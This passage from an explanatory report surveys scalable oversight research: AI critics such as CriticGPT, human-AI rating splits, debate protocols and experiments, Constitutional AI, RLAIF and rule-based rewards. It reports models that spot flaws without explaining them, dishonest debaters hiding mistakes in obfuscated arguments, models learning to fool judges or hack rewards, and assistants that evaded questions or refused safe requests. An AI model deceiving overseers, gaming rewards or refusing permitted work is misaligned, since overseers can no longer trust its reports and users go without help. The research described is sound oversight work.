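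Training the critic also takes labor. The training data for this task included about 15,000 critiques written by people and 42,000 human judgments of whether a critique was helpful. If a critique took six minutes to write and a judgment took one minute, that is about 2,200 hours of work. A critic that saves six minutes per summary would save that much time after about 22,000 summaries. Less labor is needed when a general-purpose model can write the critiques, and Saunders and colleagues found that InstructGPT models wrote surprisingly helpful ones without being trained to.

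### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't explain

A model may be able to classify an answer as flawed but fail to write a critique that shows a person why. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by having a model write two summaries of the same text and choosing between them in two ways. In one, they kept the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the other, they had the model critique each summary, had a person check both critiques, and kept the summary with the less serious flaw.

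Selecting summaries by the model's own ratings gave better results than selecting them by critiques, and the gap was about as wide for large models as for small ones. Among the simpler tasks, critiques did better than the ratings on addition and reading comprehension but worse on a logic puzzle.

The gap limits how much critiques can help oversight, since a person who relies on them won't learn of flaws that the model leaves out. Part of the gap may be harmless, because the model might recognize the writing style of labelers who make more mistakes, which would improve its ratings without giving it a particular flaw to point out.

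Jan Leike, who worked on the project, found the gap surprisingly small. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he reported that his team had since struggled to reproduce it cleanly in toy tasks or in code, but he worried that the gap didn't shrink as models grew. He was also surprised that help had such a large effect on an easy task, and suggested the labelers may not have been very careful.

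### Working with an unreliable assistant

A critic that is often wrong could do more harm than good. Bowman and colleagues tested whether people can get reliable answers from an assistant they can't trust. They used sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, in which the model has to know more than the participants but less than experts. The experts' answers are used to judge how well the participants did.

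Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialized exams. Others were about a 5,000-word story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had five minutes for each question.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
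| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The story test measured quality at a fixed time. In five minutes, people did far better with the assistant than without it, but not as well as with an unhurried reading. For the exam questions, Bowman and colleagues reported only accuracy. Conversations with the assistant on those questions averaged 11 turns and two restarts, so the help may well have made people slower.

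Help also made people more confident than they should have been. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible and the participants had no way to check them. Some learned to ask for individual facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them.

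This is weak evidence about the value of an assistant, because there were only four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues started with five and excluded the best one in each group, since the experiment needed people who knew less than the model. The two excluded participants scored 84% and 89% without help, higher than the average participant with help. For tasks like these, hiring a more capable person might have worked better than supplying an assistant. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn when to trust the model, but in real oversight often nobody has the correct answer.

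### CriticGPT and bugs in code

Reviewing code takes much longer than checking a short summary. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python spent about 50 minutes on a typical review. At $30 an hour, each review costs $25, about 19 times Banerjee and colleagues' price for comparing two chatbot answers.

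OpenAI researchers trained a critic from the GPT-4 family, called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT. Knowing where the bug was helped contractors agree on which critique was best.

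McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on two kinds of bug. Inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find, but differed from the mistakes ChatGPT usually makes. Natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, but they were easier than average because a labeler had already caught each one. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for natural ones. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did.

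In a third arrangement, a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. These reviews were more complete than those of unaided contractors, who tended to write fewer comments, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Contractors preferred them to unaided reviews 60% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's reviews to unaided ones. The person's contribution was to remove false alarms, so the combined reviews had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than reviews by people alone.

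A critic that makes more comments catches more bugs and raises more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing one according to its reward model score plus a bonus for length. They didn't know which balance would be best for training. False alarms also take up reviewers' time. If each comment takes five minutes to check and only one in four is right, reviewers waste 15 minutes on the other three.

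CriticGPT was also useful for choosing which answers to recheck. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first labeler had rated flawless, most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, a second person checked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second labelers rechecked flawless answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. If the checks take equally long, an hour of checking finds about four times as many serious problems when the critic chooses the answers.

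McAleese and colleagues didn't measure whether CriticGPT made reviews faster. They also assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, because training separate policies with and without critiques was too expensive. They noted that this assumption could fail if critics introduce consistent mistakes that a policy could learn to exploit.

### Leaving people the uncertain cases

When a model judges better than most people, developers can have it handle the cases it is sure of and use people for the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers that raters had to mark as accurate or inaccurate. Their AI rater searched the web, collected quotations and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

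The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people recruited through Prolific were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3%. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the evidence the AI had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

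Jain and colleagues aimed to improve quality, but their figures also suggest a saving in labor. Unaided people rated about 25 sentences an hour, so rating every sentence once would take 76 hours. People with the AI's evidence rated about 15 of the harder sentences an hour, so rating all 280 of them once would take 19 hours.

The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which probably inflates the result a little. The AI rater's high-confidence mistakes are a more serious problem, and Christiano had worried about errors of this kind. The rater made about 236 mistakes, roughly 125 of them in sentences that no person would have checked.

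### Help that leads people astray

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers warned that a person who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of involving a person. Jain and colleagues measured this over-reliance by showing different groups different parts of the AI's output for the uncertain sentences.

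Showing people only search results and quotations worked best. When the AI's verdict was right, this raised their accuracy from 71% to 79%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64%, compared with 62% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong. The AI was right on about 60% of these sentences, so a 15-point gain where it was right is canceled by a loss of about 22 points where it was wrong, and this kind of help brought no significant improvement overall. On the full set, the AI was right 88% of the time. If people reacted the same way there, the help would appear to improve accuracy greatly, although people would mostly be adopting the AI's verdicts.

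The best kind of help also changed as people gained experience. In a later round, their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence alone no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than having no help. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether its assistant still helps, using sentences with known answers, which take careful human work to produce.

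### Faster and more accurate at once

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of saving in a trial on legal cases where a court can rule for a debt collector because the defendant never responded. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen requirements, and a case file averages 55 pages. The researchers built an assistant that gives a recommendation on each requirement and highlights the supporting text in the case file.

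In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement. The gains were largest for requirements that meant searching many documents. The study didn't involve training AI, but the students' work resembles checking a long answer against its sources.

It also fits other evidence that people benefit most from being led to the right passage. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

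| Study | Time per judgment | Quality of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | No appreciable change | About 50% more flaws found |
| Bowman and colleagues | Limited to five minutes for story questions, not reported for exams | 18 points higher on exams, 28 on stories |
| McAleese and colleagues | Savings not measured | Reviews with help preferred 60% of the time |
| Jain and colleagues | Not the aim, but people judge only 15% of cases | 91.3% correct, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone |
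| Worledge and colleagues | 25.9% less | 6.0% more accurate |

### When a person adds nothing

Suppose a model's verdicts are right a share q of the time, and a person reviews each one. The person wrongly overturns a share f of the correct verdicts and corrects a share c of the wrong ones. The person improves the result only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes:

(1 − q) × c > q × f

If f is 5% and the model is right 90% of the time, the person has to correct more than 45% of its mistakes to improve the result. At 95% accuracy, they have to correct more than 95%. Above about 95.2% accuracy, even someone who catches every mistake makes the result worse, because they overturn more correct verdicts than there are mistakes to fix. Giving the person only the cases where the model is uncertain postpones this point, since q is lower among those cases.

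Critiques can also fail because the flaws are too hard for the critic to find. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, only one of which passed the tests, and 20 minutes to identify it without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't help significantly. The researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but only one critique of each solution. They suspected the critic needed more computing to find such subtle bugs.

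To defend his assumption that checking work is easier than doing it, Leike cited a large machine-learning conference where a paper takes over a thousand hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. The agreement rate is weaker support than it appears, because committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. Leike made an exception for code that a malicious system might have written, because rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw if reviewers can't safely run it.

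## Debate between models with a human judge

A model's critique can be wrong too, and a person reading it has to work that out alone. In debate, a second model responds to the critique, so the person only has to judge the point on which the two models still disagree.

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and the judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had seen only the two answers might have picked Bali because it sounds warmer, without thinking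 about passports.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best way to win, and a model that trains by playing against itself should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a given setting. After training, the model can answer without debating, so the human labor goes into training.

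### One path through the argument

Debate should save labor because the judge doesn't read the whole argument for an answer. Suppose an answer rests on five claims, each of those rests on five narrower claims, and so on. Alice states the first five claims, and Bob picks the one he thinks is false. Alice supports that claim with five more, Bob again picks one, and they continue until they reach a claim that the judge can check directly.

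| Levels of claims | Claims in the whole argument | Claims the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 780 | 20 |
| 6 | 19,530 | 30 |

At two minutes per claim, a judge would need 26 hours to read the full four-level argument but only 40 minutes to judge it as a debate. The judge can ignore the other 760 claims because Bob, trying to win, had every reason to attack the weakest one.

An opponent can lead the judge to a mistake that random checking would usually miss. When Christiano had a person check a count of primes by following a randomly chosen path, a single mistake turned up only once in 8,000 tries. Irving and colleagues use nearly the same puzzle but let the opponent, Bob, choose the path. Suppose Alice claims that there are 1,029 primes up to 8,192, which is one too many because she has counted 8,051. Asked how many lie in each half of the range, she answers 564 and 465.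 Bob says that the second number is wrong. Alice splits that half again, Bob again picks a side, and after 13 rounds only 8,051 is left. The judge divides it by 83 and gets 97, so it is not prime. With 13 additions and one division, the judge finds the mistake every time.

This works only if Bob knows which half is wrong.

### The analogy with complexity theory

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the time or memory they require grows with their size. Growth is polynomial if it follows a fixed power of the size, such as its square, and problems whose required time grows this way count as manageable. To get a precise result, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time.

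A program that runs in polynomial time can solve the problems in the class P by itself. If it only has to check an answer that someone else proposes, it can handle the class NP, which includes large sudokus. If two debaters argue before it for a polynomial number of turns, and both play perfectly, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in many board games. Most researchers believe it is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

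In the proof, the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy. They ran one small test with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier recognized 59.4% of handwritten digits from six random pixels. When an honest player and a lying one took turns revealing six pixels in total, it picked the right digit 88.9% of the time.

### How many human judgments a debate needs

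Real models have limited computing power. If the honest debater needed far more of it than the liar, debate would fail in practice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, looked for debates that are cheap for the honest debater as well as for the judge. They modeled human judgment as a black box that debaters and judge can consult. Their main theorem for fixed human answers covers any task that a program can complete in T steps, asking for human judgments on texts of length l along the way. For every such task there is a debate in which the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and in which

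- the honest debater's work is proportional to T × log T
- the judge's work is proportional to l × log T
- the number of human judgments is a constant that doesn't depend on T

One model writes out every step of its argument, the other picks out a step as wrong, and the judge checks that step. Each model may also question separate copies of the other that haven't seen the rest of the debate, which makes a false story harder to keep consistent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. An expert working alone would have to read the whole contract, but one judging a debate would read only a few sentences, however long the contract was.

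People don't always give the same answer to the same question, and a second theorem allows for this. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and Alice leaves one out. She has to state the probability that a person would find a clear flaw in that study, say 75%. If Bob objects, a group of raters answers the question, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw.

The number of judgments is then proportional to K², where K measures how much small shifts in the raters' answers change the final answer. If K stays the same as tasks get longer, so does the number of judgments. If K grows as fast as the square root of T, the saving disappears.

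The number of human judgments can be constant and still be large. In the published protocol, the judge draws 192 × (150K)² × log 100 samples to settle one disputed step. For K = 1, that is about 20 million human judgments, which would cost $1.6 million even at the 8 cents paid for a TikTok label. The protocol needs this many because the judge has to detect from the raters' answers whether Alice's probability is off by as little as a sixth of a percentage point. A practical version might need far fewer, since the proof requires only that the number be fixed, and the paper's computer-checked version uses different constants.

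The theorems also assume that both debaters can predict human judgment very accurately on any question, and that a person with enough time could have checked the whole chain of reasoning. Researchers don't yet know what happens when people are reliably wrong about some steps. The constant applies to one debate, and the theorems don't limit how many debates a model needs in training. Ziegler and colleagues' summary models needed two million episodes.

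In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For a computation with s elementary steps, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. With a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob is pointing to and three more to check it. This result again assumes all-powerful debaters, and the count doesn't include the time a person needs to understand those bits.

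### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on people debating physics questions before human judges. The researchers changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or exploiting ambiguous words. Even after these changes, a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a fatal mistake that neither side could find.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. The honest debater can show with a standard test that the number has smaller factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but identifying the false one would be a step towards factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do. The dishonest debater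 can likewise say that there must be a mistake somewhere in the honest proof.

The trick works without cryptography. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then argues for that claim in the same way. After many rounds, they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support nearly anything. Barnes and Christiano did this for every physics question they had been studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string.

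Honest arguments didn't look very different. Two of them had 20 to 30 claims with less than about half of the argument written out, and a mistake in any of many claims could have invalidated the whole argument. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

Without an opponent who can find the flaw, the judge has to check steps at random. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, the judge has to check 950 steps for a 95% chance of finding it. At two minutes each, that takes about 32 hours, nearly as long as checking every step. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that a developer who could have that many steps checked wouldn't need a debate. The two sides could write out their arguments in full, and a model that imitates a human checker could check them. That would replace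 human labor with computing, but only if the model judged each step accurately.

### A debater who gives probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Alice still splits her claim into parts, but Bob gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to name the false one. To win, Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is too high or too low.

In the RSA example, Bob can say that each of the two claims has a 50% chance of being true. Alice can't show he is wrong about either one without knowing where the factors lie, so she faces the same difficulty he does. For a 1,000-step argument with one hidden flaw, Bob can give every step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37%, too low to support Alice's conclusion.

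A dishonest Bob could do the same to a sound argument. Alice would then have to prove that a step is certain and not merely 99.9% likely, and humans would have to judge about 3,000 such steps to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure at that rate. The protocol therefore relies on a stability assumption, that the conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities shift slightly. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computing as the opponent. An argument that fails if any one of a thousand steps fails doesn't meet the condition, so the protocol helps most with conclusions that several independent lines of evidence support.

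### Experiments with human judges

The early experiments used stories of about 5,000 words. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about the stories and support their arguments with quotations. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, with access to the story. Some also saw the quotations, and some saw both the quotations and the arguments.

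Workers who saw the story and quotations without the arguments were the most accurate. They took a median of 54 seconds, compared with 57 for those who also had the arguments and 69 for those who had only the story. So the quotations saved some time, much as highlighting did for the law students in the default judgment study.

The writers in the earlier study hadn't answered one another, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The 16 judges, the better half of a pool of 32, had up to five minutes per judgment. They were right 72.2% of the time after reading both rounds and 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, a difference that could be due to chance. In the pilot, the selected judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the opening arguments, 56 seconds on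 the counterarguments and 117 seconds on the story, so reading the debate took about as long as looking through the story.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judges read the story. The judges saw only the quotations that the debaters chose to reveal, but they could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. Most of the debaters were members of New York University's debate team. The researchers compared debate with what they called consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, where a model may learn to convince people of things that aren't true.

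| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who chose the right answer | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |

Before the sessions started, judges nearly always rated the two answers about equally likely, so a judge without any help would have been right about half the time. Because some questions were faulty, Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was 92.5%.

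Sessions averaged about 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. The story would take 20 minutes, though judges also spent time writing questions during the sessions. The experiment itself saved no labor, because people wrote the debates. When GPT-4 did the debating, judges were no longer more accurate after debates (78%) than after consultancies (80%), partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers and kept repeating quotations.

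A few months later, Khan and colleagues repeated the hidden-story test with better language models as debaters and got better results, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without it.

These judges all started without an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instead recruited judges with either mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after a consultancy.

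*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these experiments, with 507 people. The debates covered little-known scientific and technical developments, such as "mirror life", and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Each judge read one debate of at most 600 words, which would take two or three minutes.

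The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which would fit a group of 92 judges with 15 more answering correctly. Consultancy made no significant difference. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance, so there is little evidence that the judges learned anything beyond the point in dispute.

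The gain is real but leaves these judges only eight percentage points above chance. They also had to choose between two copies of the same model that disagreed about the facts, with no passage of text to settle the matter. In the hidden-story tests, any quotation is certain to be genuine.

### Models in the judge's seat

Carro and colleagues also had models judge the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Both models answered far more accurately before any debate than the human judges did afterward. For questions like these, which may have appeared in a model's training data, a developer would get better labels by asking a model than by paying people to judge a debate.

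Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models to judge stronger ones. According to Carro and colleagues, that work found that when the debaters had no information the judge lacked, debate did not reliably beat having the judge answer the question directly. They also report that a 2026 study found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

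The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Judges | What they read | Correct with debate | Correct without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 selected freelancers | Arguments, quotations and the story, in up to 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues | Students and researchers | About 1,000 words | 84% | About 50% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Arguments and quotations | 88% | 60% |
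| Khan and colleagues | Weaker models | Arguments and quotations | 76% | 48% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Up to 600 words | 57.6% | 41.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Up to 600 words | 90% | 85% |

Most of this work tests whether a debate helps a judge, not whether training on debates makes a model more honest. Researchers who train on debates have mostly used models as judges, because training takes so many judgments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player solves a problem, the other criticizes the solution, and the first replies. Carro and colleagues describe it as the first evidence that debate training makes models less likely to exploit a judge's mistakes than ordinary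 training on a model's judgments does. They also cite a 2026 study in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters still learned to fool the judge.

### Training the judges

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear, which would make flattering their prejudices the best debate strategy. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that only experiments on people could settle such questions about human reasoning, emotion and bias. They wanted this research to start before models improved, with people playing the debaters, as they later did at New York University. Some problems, they thought, might show up only when judges discussed realistic questions about values. They announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists to do the work.

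Judges in the New York University experiment varied widely in accuracy. The best two got all 36 of their debates right, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. When judges were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. Practice and a rule requiring a second round would probably prevent some of these mistakes.

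Finding and training good judges also takes labor. Suppose a developer wants people to judge 100,000 debates at four minutes each, which is about 6,700 hours of work. If it trains 200 candidates for ten hours each and keeps the better half, the training adds 2,000 hours, or 30%.

Asking several people to judge each debate takes much more human time. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote, and in Carro and colleagues' experiment the best result for human judges, 65.3%, came from votes weighted by confidence. Five judges who each spend four minutes on a debate use 20 minutes in total, as long as one person would have needed to read the story.

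## Written principles and AI feedback in place of human labels

Critiques and debates help a person judge an answer, but a developer can also have a model do the judging, so that people only write the principles it applies. Researchers call the resulting labels AI feedback and training on them reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A model's label can cost less than a hundredth as much as a person's, but people then have to check whether the model judges as they would.

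### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues' 2022 assistant recommended therapy too readily and refused to discuss many controversial subjects. After one objectionable question, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had rewarded this evasiveness, so correcting it in the usual way would have required new labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers instead replaced the human labels about harm with 16 written principles, which they called a constitution.

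The method starts with a model that human preference labels have made helpful but not harmless, so it will often comply with a dangerous request. In the first stage, this model corrects its own answers:

1. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke harm, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi.
2. It receives one of the principles, chosen at random, and writes a critique of its answer.
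3. It rewrites the answer in light of the critique.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model has revised its answer four times.

A pretrained model then learns to imitate the revised answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests. In the second stage, a model takes the place of the people who compare answers:

1. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. A judge model reads the conversation, both answers and a random principle. One principle asks for the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
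3. The judge's probabilities for the two answers become the label. If it gives 0.6 to the first and 0.2 to the second, the label is 75% for the first.
4. A reward model learns from these labels and from human labels for helpfulness, and the policy trains against it as in RLHF.

The judge model made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, and people made 135,296 for helpfulness. People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model generated the other 140,335 from examples. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, the harmlessness comparisons would have cost about $238,000 if people had made them and $1,900 with a model.

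The written critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated criticisms, and large models did about as well when they revised their answers without one. The researchers kept the critiques because they made the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

In crowdworkers' comparisons, the new assistant was more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it was almost never evasive. This doesn't show that the model was a better judge than people, because the crowdworkers who compared the assistants were told to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, and those who made the older labels were not. An assistant trained on new human labels made with that instruction might have done as well. The clearer advantage is that the researchers could change what the judge rewarded by rewriting a few sentences.

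Assistants trained for too long still became overoptimized, giving harsh answers or adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful prompts. The researchers reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers also limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

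### The same task with both kinds of label

*Constitutional AI* didn't test human and AI labels under the same conditions. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did so at Google. They took existing sets of human comparisons, had a large language model label the same pairs, and trained one policy on each kind of label. People then judged the results:

| Task | Measure | Starting model | Human labels | AI labels |
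|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies | Preferred to the starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless replies | Rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on the first two tasks could be due to chance. When people compared the two policies' summaries directly, they chose each policy's half the time.

The AI labels matched the human ones on 78% of summary pairs, about as often as labelers and researchers agreed in Stiennon and colleagues' study. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74% versus 79% on summaries), but the final policies were equally good.

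The largest model used as a judge agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, the middle one on 74% and the smallest on 63%. Lee and colleagues estimated that even the largest cost less than a tenth as much as human labelers.

They also tried training without a reward model. The judge scored each output from 1 to 10 as the policy produced it, so every score was in effect an on-policy label. People preferred this policy's summaries 60% of the time to those of a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from a judge of the same size. Human labelers could not keep up with such a run. Ziegler and colleagues' training runs had two million episodes, and judging them would cost $2.6 million at $1.30 each or about $20,000 at a cent each. But a policy can learn to exploit a fixed judge, just as it can a frozen reward model.

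### Rules that a model can check

The principles in *Constitutional AI* were general, which left the judge to decide what counted as harmful. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed approach from OpenAI, where human labeling had also caused problems. When ranking replies to people who mentioned self-harm, some labelers favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

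Mu and colleagues found that models judged narrow questions more accurately than broad ones. They therefore broke their policy down into yes-or-no statements, such as whether an answer contains a short apology or criticizes the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward adds these estimates to the score of an ordinary reward model:

total reward = r + w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + …

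Here r is the score from a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness, φ₁ is the probability that the first statement is true, and w₁ is its weight. The example below uses invented numbers and three statements, for a request that the model should refuse:

| Answer | r | Refuses (weight 1) | Scolds the user (weight −1.5) | Contains forbidden content (weight −3) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
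| Polite refusal | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.42 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Forbidden instructions | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 | −0.92 |

The helpfulness model alone would reward the forbidden instructions most. The rules reverse the order. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write good and bad answers on purpose, so the correct order was known in advance. For each pair they then minimized

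loss = max(0, 1 + reward of the worse answer − reward of the better answer)

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1, as it does for every pair in the example. With only about 20 weights, this takes a few minutes on a laptop.

The researchers labeled 518 answers by hand to test and improve the grader's instructions. For comparison, they also had experienced annotators rate four answers to each of about 6,700 safety prompts. In a test where researchers judged answers without knowing which model wrote them, the results were:

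| Reward during training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness labels and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused about one safe request in seven. An earlier version had refused every safe request in the test set because only a third of the labeled safe requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model hadn't learned to score such refusals low. The annotators had followed their instructions, which asked for varied answers without saying how many should be refusals, and the researchers discovered the gap only after training a policy. They fixed the data by adding refusals by hand.

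Comparing equal numbers of labels would be a fairer test of how useful each label is. When Mu and colleagues cut the human data to 518 answers, the policy trained on it did slightly worse on both measures than the policy trained with rules, though different people had labeled the two sets.

The saving in total labor was smaller than these figures suggest, because human safety labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's data. The rest were human judgments of helpfulness, which the rules didn't replace. Mu and colleagues also expected rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, and suggested using rules there for what is easy to check and human labels for the rest. The method also needed a strong grader. A model about the size of GPT-4 classified the statements correctly 94% of the time, but the smallest model they tried did so only 44% of the time.

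### What a fixed budget buys

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels on the same number of examples. But AI labels cost much less, so a developer with a fixed budget is choosing between a few human labels and many AI ones. Banerjee and colleagues tested that choice.

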